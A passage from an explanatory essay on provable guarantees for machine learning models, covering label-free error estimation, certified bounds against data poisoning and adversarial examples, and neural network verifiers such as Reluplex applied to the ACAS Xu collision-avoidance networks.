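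A simple case shows why three views are enough. Suppose three classifiers answer the same yes-or-no question, each from its own view, and each is as reliable on "yes" cases as on "no" cases. Classifier 1 is right with probability p₁ and classifier 2 with probability p₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

2 × (how often 1 and 2 agree) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

If 1 and 2 agree 74 percent of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66 percent, and 2 and 3 agree 62 percent, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so p₁ = 0.9. The same method, which uses no labels, gives p₂ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.7.

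The equation also has the solution p₁ = 0.1, where all three classifiers are usually wrong. Unlabelled data can't rule this out, because the images would look exactly the same if the meanings of the digits 0 and 1 were swapped after training. Steinhardt and Liang therefore assume that the model is at least roughly aligned with the true labels.

Their method also handles many classes and losses that depend on how confident the model is. The number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the number of weights. They tested it on a version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which they built each image from the pixels of three images of the same digit. A model trained on normal images then classified dimmed ones, and the estimated loss stayed close to the true loss.

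If the three-view assumption holds, the real error is close to the estimate. Steinhardt and Liang compare this conditional guarantee to a contract in software. They built their test images to satisfy the assumption, but ordinary data often won't. For example, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, and an unusual style affects every part of the image. Several views can then be wrong together, and because they agree, the method may underestimate the error.

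Statistical guarantees have also improved for new data from the same source as the training data. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) reports a limit of 12.4 percent on the average error of a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the textbook formula from the first section gives a useless limit far above 100 percent, even for a network with just a million weights.

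### Limiting the damage from poisoned data

Many systems learn from data that strangers supply, and anyone who can open a user account may be able to add false examples, which is called data poisoning. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), which FLI partly funded, studies a defender who removes outliers and then trains on the remaining data. The attacker knows the clean data and the defender's method, and may add a fixed share of false points.

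For any choice of weights θ, consider this quantity:

U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + share of false points × largest loss on any point that passes the filter

For a fixed θ, the most damaging attack puts all the false points where the loss is largest, which gives a total loss of U(θ). Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss can't exceed U(θ) for any θ. If some θ has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and a largest loss of 0.2 on any allowed point, adding 30 false points for every 100 clean ones can't raise the trained model's total loss per clean point above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. The algorithm repeatedly finds the worst allowed point for the current model and adjusts the model to reduce its loss there. The lowest U(θ) it finds is the bound, and the points it finds form an attack to compare with the bound.

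The first experiments used an idealised filter that knows the true average of each class. With 30 percent poison, the certified limit on the error was 7 percent for telling 1s from 7s and 10 percent for telling dogs from fish. No attack the researchers tried raised the error above 4 percent on either task. Film reviews were much easier to attack because the data has many irrelevant features in which an attacker can hide, and 3 percent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. A realistic filter computes the averages from the poisoned data, so the false points shift the filter too. With this filter, 30 percent poison raised the error on 1s and 7s from 1 to 40 percent.

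The bound is approximate. It assumes that the loss on training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the filter doesn't throw away clean points that matter. It also requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover neural networks. Computing it requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes attacks that defeat some filters of this type.

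### Local robustness

The third guarantee, which concerns adversarial examples, is the closest of the three to formal verification. An MNIST image is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A model is locally robust at an image x, for a distance ε, if it gives the same answer for every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε.

Testing can't establish that a model is robust. Even if each pixel could only go up by ε or down by ε, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to try. Researchers usually run an attack, which searches for a changed image that the model misclassifies. A successful attack proves that the model isn't robust, but a failed one proves little, because a better attack might succeed. Exact methods existed by 2017, but they could take hours for one image on a small network.

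*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) computes an upper bound on how much any allowed change to the input can raise a wrong answer's score relative to the correct answer's. If the bound is too small to change the model's answer, it certifies that no attack within the allowed distance works. If the bound is larger, such an attack may or may not exist.

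### Deriving the bound

Let f(x) be the model's score for a wrong class minus its score for the right class. An attack succeeds if it finds an allowed image x′ with f(x′) > 0. The derivation has four steps.

1. Suppose first that f is linear, with weight wᵢ on pixel i. The best attack raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. This adds exactly ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to f.
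2. For other functions, the slopes with respect to the pixels (the gradient) take the place of the weights. They change from place to place, so consider the straight line from x to x′. The total change in f along the line is at most ε times the largest sum of absolute slopes anywhere within the allowed distance.
3. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the slope with respect to pixel i is the sum of vⱼsⱼWⱼᵢ over all ReLUs j. Here Wⱼᵢ is the weight from the pixel to the ReLU, vⱼ is the ReLU's effect on f, and sⱼ is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. Nobody knows which combinations occur near x, so the bound allows every sⱼ to be any number between 0 and 1.
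4. The task is now to choose the sⱼ, and a sign for each pixel, so that the sum of absolute slopes is as large as possible. Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so the last step replaces it with an easier problem whose answer is never smaller.

The three-ReLU network from the first section shows what steps 2 and 3 do. If f is its output, the slope at x = 0.295 is zero, but raising x by 0.015 takes the output from 0 to 1. A defence based only on the slope at that point would miss this change. Step 2 accounts for the slope of 100 just above 0.30, so it limits the change in output to 0.015 × 100 = 1.5. Step 3 is less accurate. The ReLUs contribute slopes of 100, −200 and 100, and the bound allows the first and third to be on while the second is off, which can't happen. The resulting slope of 200 gives a limit of 3.

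Step 4 resembles MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Both involve maximising a sum of products of numbers between −1 and 1 (after rescaling the sⱼ). Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 how to approximate MAXCUT by replacing each number with a vector of length at most 1, and each product with the dot product of two vectors. Numbers are the special case where all the vectors lie on one line, so allowing other directions can't lower the maximum, and the new maximum is an upper bound on the original. The new problem is also convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest.

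If P is the table of all the dot products, the bound is

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) × the largest possible value of ⟨M, P⟩

where M contains the network's weights and ⟨M, P⟩ means multiplying matching entries of the two tables and adding up the results. P may be any table of dot products whose diagonal entries are at most 1. Mathematicians call such tables positive semidefinite, and the problem is a semidefinite program.

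The last term doesn't depend on the image, so one calculation for each pair of classes covers every image. Ten digits require 45 calculations of about 10 minutes each. If the last term is 2.5 for some pair, an image whose right class leads the wrong one by 3 points has a certificate against that wrong class, but an image with a lead of 2 points doesn't.

### Training against the bound

For networks trained in the ordinary way, this bound is too high to be useful. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore made it part of the training objective, so that the network learns to classify well and to have a low bound. Solving the semidefinite programs after every small adjustment of the weights would take far too long, but there is a shortcut. Pick any list c of non-negative numbers, one for each row of M. Then

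⟨M, P⟩ = ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ + (c₁P₁₁ + c₂P₂₂ + …) ≤ Dλ + (c₁ + c₂ + …)

Here diag(c) is the table with c on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, D is the number of rows, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c), or 0 if that is negative. The inequality holds because the diagonal entries of P are at most 1. So every c gives a valid bound, and the tightest of these bounds equals the value of the semidefinite program. Training can adjust c together with the weights, and each step only requires computing largest eigenvalues, which standard methods do quickly.

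The usual alternative, adversarial training, trains the network to resist a particular attack. The loss under that attack may be lower than under the best attack, so training can favour weights that merely make the attack fail. An upper bound can only overestimate the loss under the best attack, so weights for which the bound is loose look worse than they are, and training avoids them. Raghunathan and colleagues compare this to writing a program to be easy to verify, as Certigrad's developers did.

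They trained a network with 500 hidden ReLUs on MNIST. It misclassified 4.2 percent of unchanged test images, and its certificate guarantees that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can cause more than 35 percent test error. A strong attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the loss, caused about 16 percent test error, so the worst case is between about 16 and 35 percent. The guarantee covers infinitely many versions of each of the 10,000 test images, but the error rate on other people's handwriting can still only be estimated statistically.

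### A tighter bound for deeper networks

The first bound works only for one hidden layer, and it ignores which ReLUs can be on together. Later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, removed both limits. They used the fact that z = max(0, x) is equivalent to three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, and z(z − x) = 0

The third condition makes z equal to 0 or x, and the other two make it the larger of them. All three contain only single variables and products of two variables, so the step from numbers to vectors works as before. Each further layer adds more conditions of the same form.

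This bound improves on simpler methods by considering the ReLUs jointly. Take two inputs between −ε and ε, and two ReLUs that compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). The sum of their outputs is never more than 2ε. A standard linear bound treats each ReLU separately and gives 3ε, while the semidefinite bound gives about 2.41ε. For networks with random weights, the researchers prove that the gap between the two bounds grows with the size of the network.

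They tested the new bound on three networks trained with other methods. The figures are percentages of 1,000 MNIST test images, when each pixel can change by up to 0.1.

| How the network was trained | Fooled by PGD | No certificate, first semidefinite bound | No certificate, linear bound | No certificate, new semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first semidefinite bound | 15 | 35 | 97 | 20 |
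| Against a linear bound | 18 | 93 | 22 | 20 |
| Against PGD attacks (four layers) | 9 | not applicable | 100 | 18 |

The older bounds work only on networks trained to suit them. The new one gives useful results for all three networks, and it cuts the uncertified share for the first from 35 to 20 percent without changing the weights. Much of the gap in the earlier result therefore came from the bound rather than the network. But the new calculation must be repeated for each image and took about 25 minutes each time, compared with 5 for the linear bound. Solvers of the time couldn't handle it for the convolutional networks that do best on images.

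In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied when the new bound is exact. He used a modified attack that looks for the smallest change that brings the network's output close to a chosen target. For one hidden layer, the bound is exact under fairly mild conditions. For several layers, it is usually too conservative, a serious limitation because most useful networks have many layers.

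### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate. In the first 2018 paper, it was 65 percent on MNIST at a distance of 0.1. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports about 98.5 percent at the same distance, which leaves little room for improvement on this small problem.

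Photographs are much harder. On CIFAR-10, the same comparison gives about 65 percent for changes of up to 2/255 and 40 percent for changes of up to 8/255. Even the larger of these distances is less than a third of the one used for MNIST. The 40 percent comes from SortNet, a network designed so that its output can't change by more than its input does. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats this family of designs as the clear leader at 8/255.

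Some of the recent gains for ReLU networks come from distillation, in which a network that is easy to certify learns from one that resists known attacks. Training for certification still lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Of the two distillation methods covered in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), one generally has higher certified accuracy and the other is more accurate on unchanged images. The images are also still small. The paper uses CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels and others of 64 by 64, on machines with four high-end graphics processors each.

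Randomised smoothing is a different method that works on larger images. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, and its certificates hold with high probability. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3 percent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, and 32.7 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 1.5. These radii usually limit the overall size of a change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), so they aren't comparable with the limits above. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an overall radius of 0.75 covers all changes of up to about 3.5/255 to each number.

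### What a certificate leaves out

A model can be robust but wrong. For example, a model that answers "7" to every image is locally robust everywhere, at any distance. The straight-line model of stopping distances in the previous section is also robust, since changing the speed by 0.1 changes its prediction by only 0.1. But at motorway speed its prediction is wrong by about 60 metres. Certified accuracy deals with this by counting only images that the model classifies correctly, which requires labels. When the model is used on a new, unlabelled image, a certificate shows only that its answer is stable.

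The guarantee also covers only changes up to the stated distance. With the first bound, one can calculate how far it extends for each image, because the limit grows in proportion to ε. If the right class leads by 3 points and the limit grows by 25 points per unit of ε, the guarantee holds up to ε = 0.12. But the changes Liang described in his grant proposal are much larger. A sensor that blacks out can turn a white pixel black, a change of 1.

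Pixel distance is a poor measure of other changes. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can completely change the pixel values along its edges, though a person would still read the same digit. Attackers have also fooled models with stickers and other plainly visible additions. In language, changing "now" to "not" alters one letter but should often change the answer, while a complete rewording may call for the same answer. Certified accuracy also doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones.

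Raghunathan and colleagues themselves discuss visible changes and rewordings. They call guarantees within a fixed distance "sufficient but not necessary" for real-world robustness, but the attacks they then list fall outside such distances, so the guarantees aren't sufficient either. Their better argument is that nobody had solved even this simple version of the problem, and that defences without proofs kept failing. Attackers broke one such defence within five days, and new attacks soon broke seven of those published at a single conference in 2018. A certificate rules out such failures for the attacks it covers.

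They also point out that their method accepts any limit on the input that uses only single variables and products of two variables, and they hope the mathematics will be useful for other kinds of attack. For stickers and rewordings, someone must first specify which changes should leave the answer the same, a problem that a tighter bound doesn't solve.

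## How the 2017 neural network verifiers work

The certificates in the previous section do not always show whether an attack exists. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or returns an input that violates it. Reluplex, which five Stanford researchers published in 2017, is a complete verifier for ReLU networks. It handles any property that can be written as linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, including local robustness.

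### A robot arm and three hidden nodes

Researchers had verified neural networks before, but only tiny ones. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella studied a network that predicts the position of a robot's hand along one axis from the angles of its six joints. In all 141 training examples, the hand was within 0.35 metres of the centre. They wanted to know how far outside this range the predictions could go.

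The hidden nodes of their network computed the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−r)), an S-shaped curve. No general procedure can reason exactly about such functions, so Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes. The slope of the curve is never more than 1/4, so over a step of width p it rises by at most p/4, and a box of that width and height can contain it. Their program then works like this:

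1. A solver looks for an input, and a point in the matching box for each hidden node, that together put the output outside the permitted range.
2. If there is no such combination, the network is safe, because the real curve lies inside the boxes.
3. If there is one, the program runs the real network on that input. If the real output is also out of range, the program has found a genuine violation.
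4. Otherwise the boxes were too coarse. The program makes them smaller and starts again.

The program found inputs for which the prediction was more than 0.55 metres from the centre, and proved that no prediction is more than 0.575 metres away. Each result took about seven seconds. An engineer who saw only the estimated typical error, 0.024 metres, would hardly have expected a prediction 0.2 metres outside the range of the training data. Pulina and Tacchella also added the false alarms from step 3 to the training set, which made the retrained networks safer.

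The blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016) raised some fair objections. If the output has to stay within a range, a line of code can cut it off at the limits. The position of the hand follows from geometry, so computing it requires no learning. The network also had only three hidden nodes. Pulina and Tacchella's later work reached at most 20 hidden nodes, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017).

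### Turning a network into constraints

Reluplex is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical combination of constraints can be satisfied. Suppose x and y are at most 3, their sum is at least 5, and either x ≤ 1 or y ≤ 1. One part of the solver handles the "either … or" and tries x ≤ 1. Another part handles the arithmetic and calculates that the sum is then at most 4, which is too small. The solver goes back and tries y ≤ 1, which fails for the same reason, so the constraints have no solution.

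To prove something about a network, one asks the solver for a violation. The query has four parts:

- the limits on the inputs
- a linear equation for each node, which gives the value that enters it as a weighted sum of values from the layer before
- a ReLU constraint for each hidden node, which states that the value leaving it is max(0, the value entering it)
- the opposite of the desired property, for instance "the output is at least 1.5"

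Any solution the solver finds contains an input that violates the property. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the property holds for every permitted input.

Everything here is linear except the ReLU constraints. An ordinary SMT solver can treat each ReLU as a choice between on and off. Once every choice is fixed, only linear constraints remain, which programs can solve quickly. But n ReLUs allow 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

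Some researchers had avoided the choices by looking only at a region so small that no ReLU switches within it. In the three-ReLU network from the first section, such a region around x = 0.295 would end at 0.30, just before the output begins to climb.

### The rules of Reluplex

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints that dates from the 1940s. Simplex gives every variable a value, at first 0, and repairs violated limits one at a time. At each step, some variables are free, and the equations determine the rest from them. The method mainly uses two operations. An update changes the value of a free variable and adjusts the variables that depend on it. A pivot rearranges an equation so that a free variable and a dependent one trade places. For example, y depends on u and v in y = u + v, but a pivot to u = y − v makes y free, so an update can change it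 directly.

If a dependent variable is outside its limits and no free variable can change within its own limits to bring it closer, the constraints have no solution. If all variables are within their limits, simplex has found a solution.

Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU two variables, one for the value that enters it and one for the value that leaves it. Their main idea was to let these two disagree for a while, as simplex lets variables be outside their limits for a while. They added the following rules:

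- **Repair.** If the two values of a ReLU don't match, change one of them to fit the other. If both are dependent variables, pivot first to make one of them free.
- **Tighten.** Use the equations to work out narrower limits for a variable from the limits of the others. If the narrower limits show that a ReLU must be on, or must be off, replace it with a linear equation.
- **Split.** Divide the problem into two, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.
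- **Succeed.** Stop when all variables are within their limits and the two values of every ReLU match.

Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after trying five times to repair it. This limit guarantees that the search ends, because in the worst case Reluplex splits on every ReLU along every branch, which leaves linear problems that simplex can solve.

### A network with two ReLUs

Katz and colleagues illustrate the rules with a network that computes

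f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

They say its output always equals its input, x, but the output is actually the absolute value of x, so the two are equal only when x is at least 0. For x = −1, the output is 1.

Call the values that enter the two ReLUs a and b, the values that leave them A and B, and the output y. The equations are a = x, b = −x and y = A + B. The first query asks for an x between 0 and 1 with y ≥ 0.5. (The published version has an extra variable for each equation, which makes no difference to the method.)

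| Step | x | a | A | b | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pivot y with A, then raise y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pivot a with x, then raise a to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At the start, y is too small. Because y depends on A and B, Reluplex rewrites its equation as A = y − B and raises y to 0.5, which also raises A to 0.5. Every variable is now within its limits, but the first ReLU doesn't hold, because its input a is 0 and its output A is 0.5. Reluplex rearranges the equations so that it can change a directly, then raises a to 0.5, which sets x to 0.5 and b to −0.5. The second ReLU correctly outputs 0 for −0.5, so x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex found it without deciding in advance which ReLU was on.

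The second task is to prove that no x between −1 and 1 gives an output above 1.5, so the query asks for y ≥ 1.5. Repairs alone get nowhere. Raising y to 1.5 raises A to 1.5, and matching a to it would require x = 1.5, which is too large. Bringing x back to 1 breaks the ReLU again. After a few such attempts, Reluplex splits on the first ReLU:

- If it is on, then A = x and x is at least 0. So b is at most 0, B is 0, and y = x, which is at most 1.
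- If it is off, then A = 0 and x is at most 0. So y = B = −x, which is again at most 1.

Neither case allows y ≥ 1.5, so the property holds.

Narrower limits can make even this split unnecessary. Suppose y is at least 1.5. Since b is at most 1, B is too, so A = y − B is at least 0.5 and the first ReLU must be on. Then x is at least 0.5, which turns the second ReLU off and means y can't be more than 1, contradicting the assumption. A method that only adds up the largest value of each ReLU gets a limit of 2, so it can't rule out y reaching 1.5.

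In larger networks, this kind of reasoning makes most splits unnecessary. In experiments by Katz and colleagues, splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. Reluplex also keeps track of which splits caused a contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction comes from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once, because no choice among them could have removed the contradiction.

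### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The test case was ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on the computers in certified aircraft. Neural networks trained to reproduce the table took up less than 3 megabytes.

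The system uses seven measurements: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The developers chose nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained one network for each combination, 45 in all. Each network takes the other five measurements as inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Earlier versions of the system had been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks.

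Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing programs on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Each query was a search for an input that makes one output at least as large as a given number.

| Program | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | about 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 | 34 minutes and 2.7 hours |
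| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

Gurobi is a program for linear and integer optimisation, and the other four competitors are SMT solvers. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the queries it could solve without splitting, and ran out of time on the rest. The SMT solvers were at a disadvantage because they used exact arithmetic, which is at least ten times slower than the rounded arithmetic in Reluplex. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison shows how quickly each program can find a satisfying input, but not how quickly it can prove that none exists.

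The evidence about proofs comes from ten properties that the researchers wanted the networks to have.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
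| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time | – |
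| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, previous advice a strong turn: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 6 |

For property 1, the average successful proof took about 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to difficulty, since all the networks have 300 and the average time per proof ranged from 5 minutes (property 4) to 50 hours (property 6). Property 7, which Reluplex couldn't decide, covers nearly every position and heading the network can receive.

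The violation of property 8 was a real error in which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also tested one network for local robustness at five inputs. For the smallest changes to the input, Reluplex usually needed only seconds, but one proof for changes ten times as large took four hours. They also defined a global version, which requires any two inputs within a set distance of each other to give similar scores. To check this, Reluplex must analyse two copies of the network together over the whole range of inputs, which worked only for small networks.

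### Why no verifier is always fast

The long running times have a theoretical explanation. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

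The argument starts from 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. It asks whether one can make a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z" all true. Katz and colleagues turn the list into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x
- "x or y or z" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z), which is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise
- the output adds up the results of all n clauses, and the query asks for an output of n

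A verifier that was fast for every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly as well.

A query can limit an input to the range from 0 to 1 but can't directly exclude the values in between. The 2017 paper tried to exclude them with two more ReLUs for each input, whose sum is max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small number ε. The query requires this sum to be between 0 and ε, which was supposed to force x to within ε of 0 or 1.

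Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that the test doesn't restrict variables to values near 0 or 1. At x = 2ε, for example, the result is 0, which the query permits. If every variable is one half, each variable and its negation pass the test. The three terms of any clause then add up to 1.5, so the clause counts as true. The query would therefore succeed for every list of clauses, including lists that have no solution.

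The repair is easy. Sälzer and Lange require

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½

which holds only for x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile fixed the problem in a longer version of their paper by requiring their own result to be between ε/2 and ε.

The other half of the argument, that the problem is in NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input itself as the evidence, but didn't show that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. The longer version still has this gap. Sälzer and Lange filled it by using a list of which ReLUs are on as the evidence. Given that list, only linear constraints remain, which can be checked quickly. This also implies that whenever a violating input exists, a reasonably short one does too. The original conclusion was therefore correct, although both parts of its proof were faulty.

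*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), an expanded version of an earlier paper, proves that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights all come from a set of three numbers (one negative, zero and one positive). It becomes easy if there is a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs. These results don't imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The networks in the proof encode logical puzzles, and there is no reason to expect networks trained to fly aircraft to resemble them.

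### Grids and triangles

Two other verifiers from the same period work differently. Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu published one of them in 2016. It checks local robustness by replacing the infinitely many inputs around an image with a finite set of points and testing whether they all get the same label. It repeats this layer by layer. The method works for many kinds of node, not just ReLUs. According to Katz and colleagues, its weakness is that a "no violation" result depends on the assumption that the chosen points represent everything between them. If the points are too far apart, they can miss a narrow peak like the one in the three-ReLU network. Katz and his co-authors were describing a competitor, but their criticism is reasonable, and Reluplex doesn't need this assumption.

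Rüdiger Ehlers's Planet, from 2017, is closer to Reluplex. It also handles ReLUs by splitting where necessary, but it begins with a better approximation of the whole network. Suppose the value a that enters a ReLU is known to lie between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. On a graph, the ReLU is then a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). Planet encloses it in the triangle with these three corners. The top edge of the triangle gives a linear limit on the value A that leaves the ReLU:

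A ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

In the network with two ReLUs, l is −1 and u is 1 for both, so the limits are A ≤ (x + 1)/2 and B ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives y ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum, so the property "never above 1.5" follows without any splits. Triangles aren't always this accurate. They produced the linear bound of 3ε in the previous section, where the true maximum was 2ε. When the triangles are too loose to settle a query, Planet uses a solver for logical formulas to decide which ReLUs to fix as on or off. Fixing a ReLU reduces its triangle to a line.

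Reluplex was built for fully connected networks, in which every node receives values from the whole previous layer. Image recognition networks usually start with convolutional layers, which extract features from small patches of the image. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Reluplex only to the layers after these. For one handwritten 6, the researchers proved that changing each extracted feature by up to 0.2 leaves the answer the same, while at 0.3 the network can answer 5. These limits apply to features, so the proof doesn't directly show how much the pixels can safely change. When Reluplex finds changed features that lead to a different answer, the researchers work backwards through the convolutional layers to find a picture that would produce those features, and they discard the result if there isn't one.

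### From the theorem to the aircraft

Reluplex rounds its numbers, which gives its proofs about ACAS Xu a weakness that proofs in Lean or HOL4 don't have. A search can take millions of pivots, and each one can add a small error. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and recalculated the equations from the original ones if it exceeded one millionth. Most experiments needed at most two recalculations. They say these precautions increase confidence but don't guarantee a correct result. The risk mainly affects proofs that no violation exists. When Reluplex reports a violation, it gives an input that anyone can run through the network to check it, but there is no equally simple check for a proof. Katz and colleagues suggested having the solver produce a proof that a separate program can check. The network on the aircraft also rounds its numbers, but the constraints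 don't account for this, and neither does Certigrad's theorem.

Someone also has to choose the right properties. Property 2 had seemed sensible but was stricter than the researchers needed. The verifier correctly showed that 35 of the 36 networks violated it, and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may be told to continue even when the intruder is far away.

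Property 3 has the opposite problem, because it is true but guarantees less than it seems to. It covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, with both aircraft flying towards each other at more than 950 feet per second. Reluplex proved that the tested networks never output "clear of conflict" there. But at those speeds the aircraft meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the two are at the same height, good advice at this point may be too late, and whether they collide depends mostly on the network's advice several seconds earlier.

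A proof that the aircraft stay apart would have to cover the whole encounter, including the equations of motion, the delay before the aircraft responds and whatever the intruder does. Platzer and his colleagues had analysed the table-based ACAS X in this way, and Katz and colleagues proposed combining this method with their own, as Prebet and colleagues later did for their simulated car. Neither proof would cover sensor errors.

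## How verification reached larger networks after 2017

Reluplex took hours to complete many of its proofs about networks with 300 ReLUs. Most of the faster verifiers that followed start with loose bounds on a network's outputs, which are quick to compute, and search only where those bounds don't settle the question.

### Intervals and zonotopes

The cheapest limits are intervals. For each node, the verifier works out the smallest and largest value it could have, given the ranges in the layer before. Take the function from the previous section,

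f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

with x between −1 and 1. Each ReLU can output anything from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives f a range of 0 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two ReLUs can't both be on. One split on the sign of x recovers it, as in Reluplex's proof.

Intervals are the simplest case of abstract interpretation, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s to analyse ordinary programs. The verifier encloses all possible values in a simple shape and passes it through the network layer by layer. If the final shape lies inside the permitted range, the property holds. In 2018, Timon Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich published AI2, which applied this method to neural networks using better shapes than boxes, mainly zonotopes. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines a zonotope as a centre plus a weighted sum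 of error terms, each between −1 and 1.

For f, a zonotope encloses the first ReLU between the parallel lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. If A and B are the outputs of the two ReLUs, then

A = x/2 + 1/4 + η₁/4 and B = −x/2 + 1/4 + η₂/4

where η₁ and η₂ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. In the sum, the x terms cancel, which leaves 1/2 + η₁/4 + η₂/4. This lies between 0 and 1, so the zonotope gets the exact range without a split. It still loses some information, since it allows A to be as low as −1/2, which no ReLU can output. Every ReLU that might switch also adds an error term. Verifiers can merge these terms to save time, at the cost of a looser shape. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, concedes that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" when the shapes are too large, but considers them effective in practice.

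### Linear bounds

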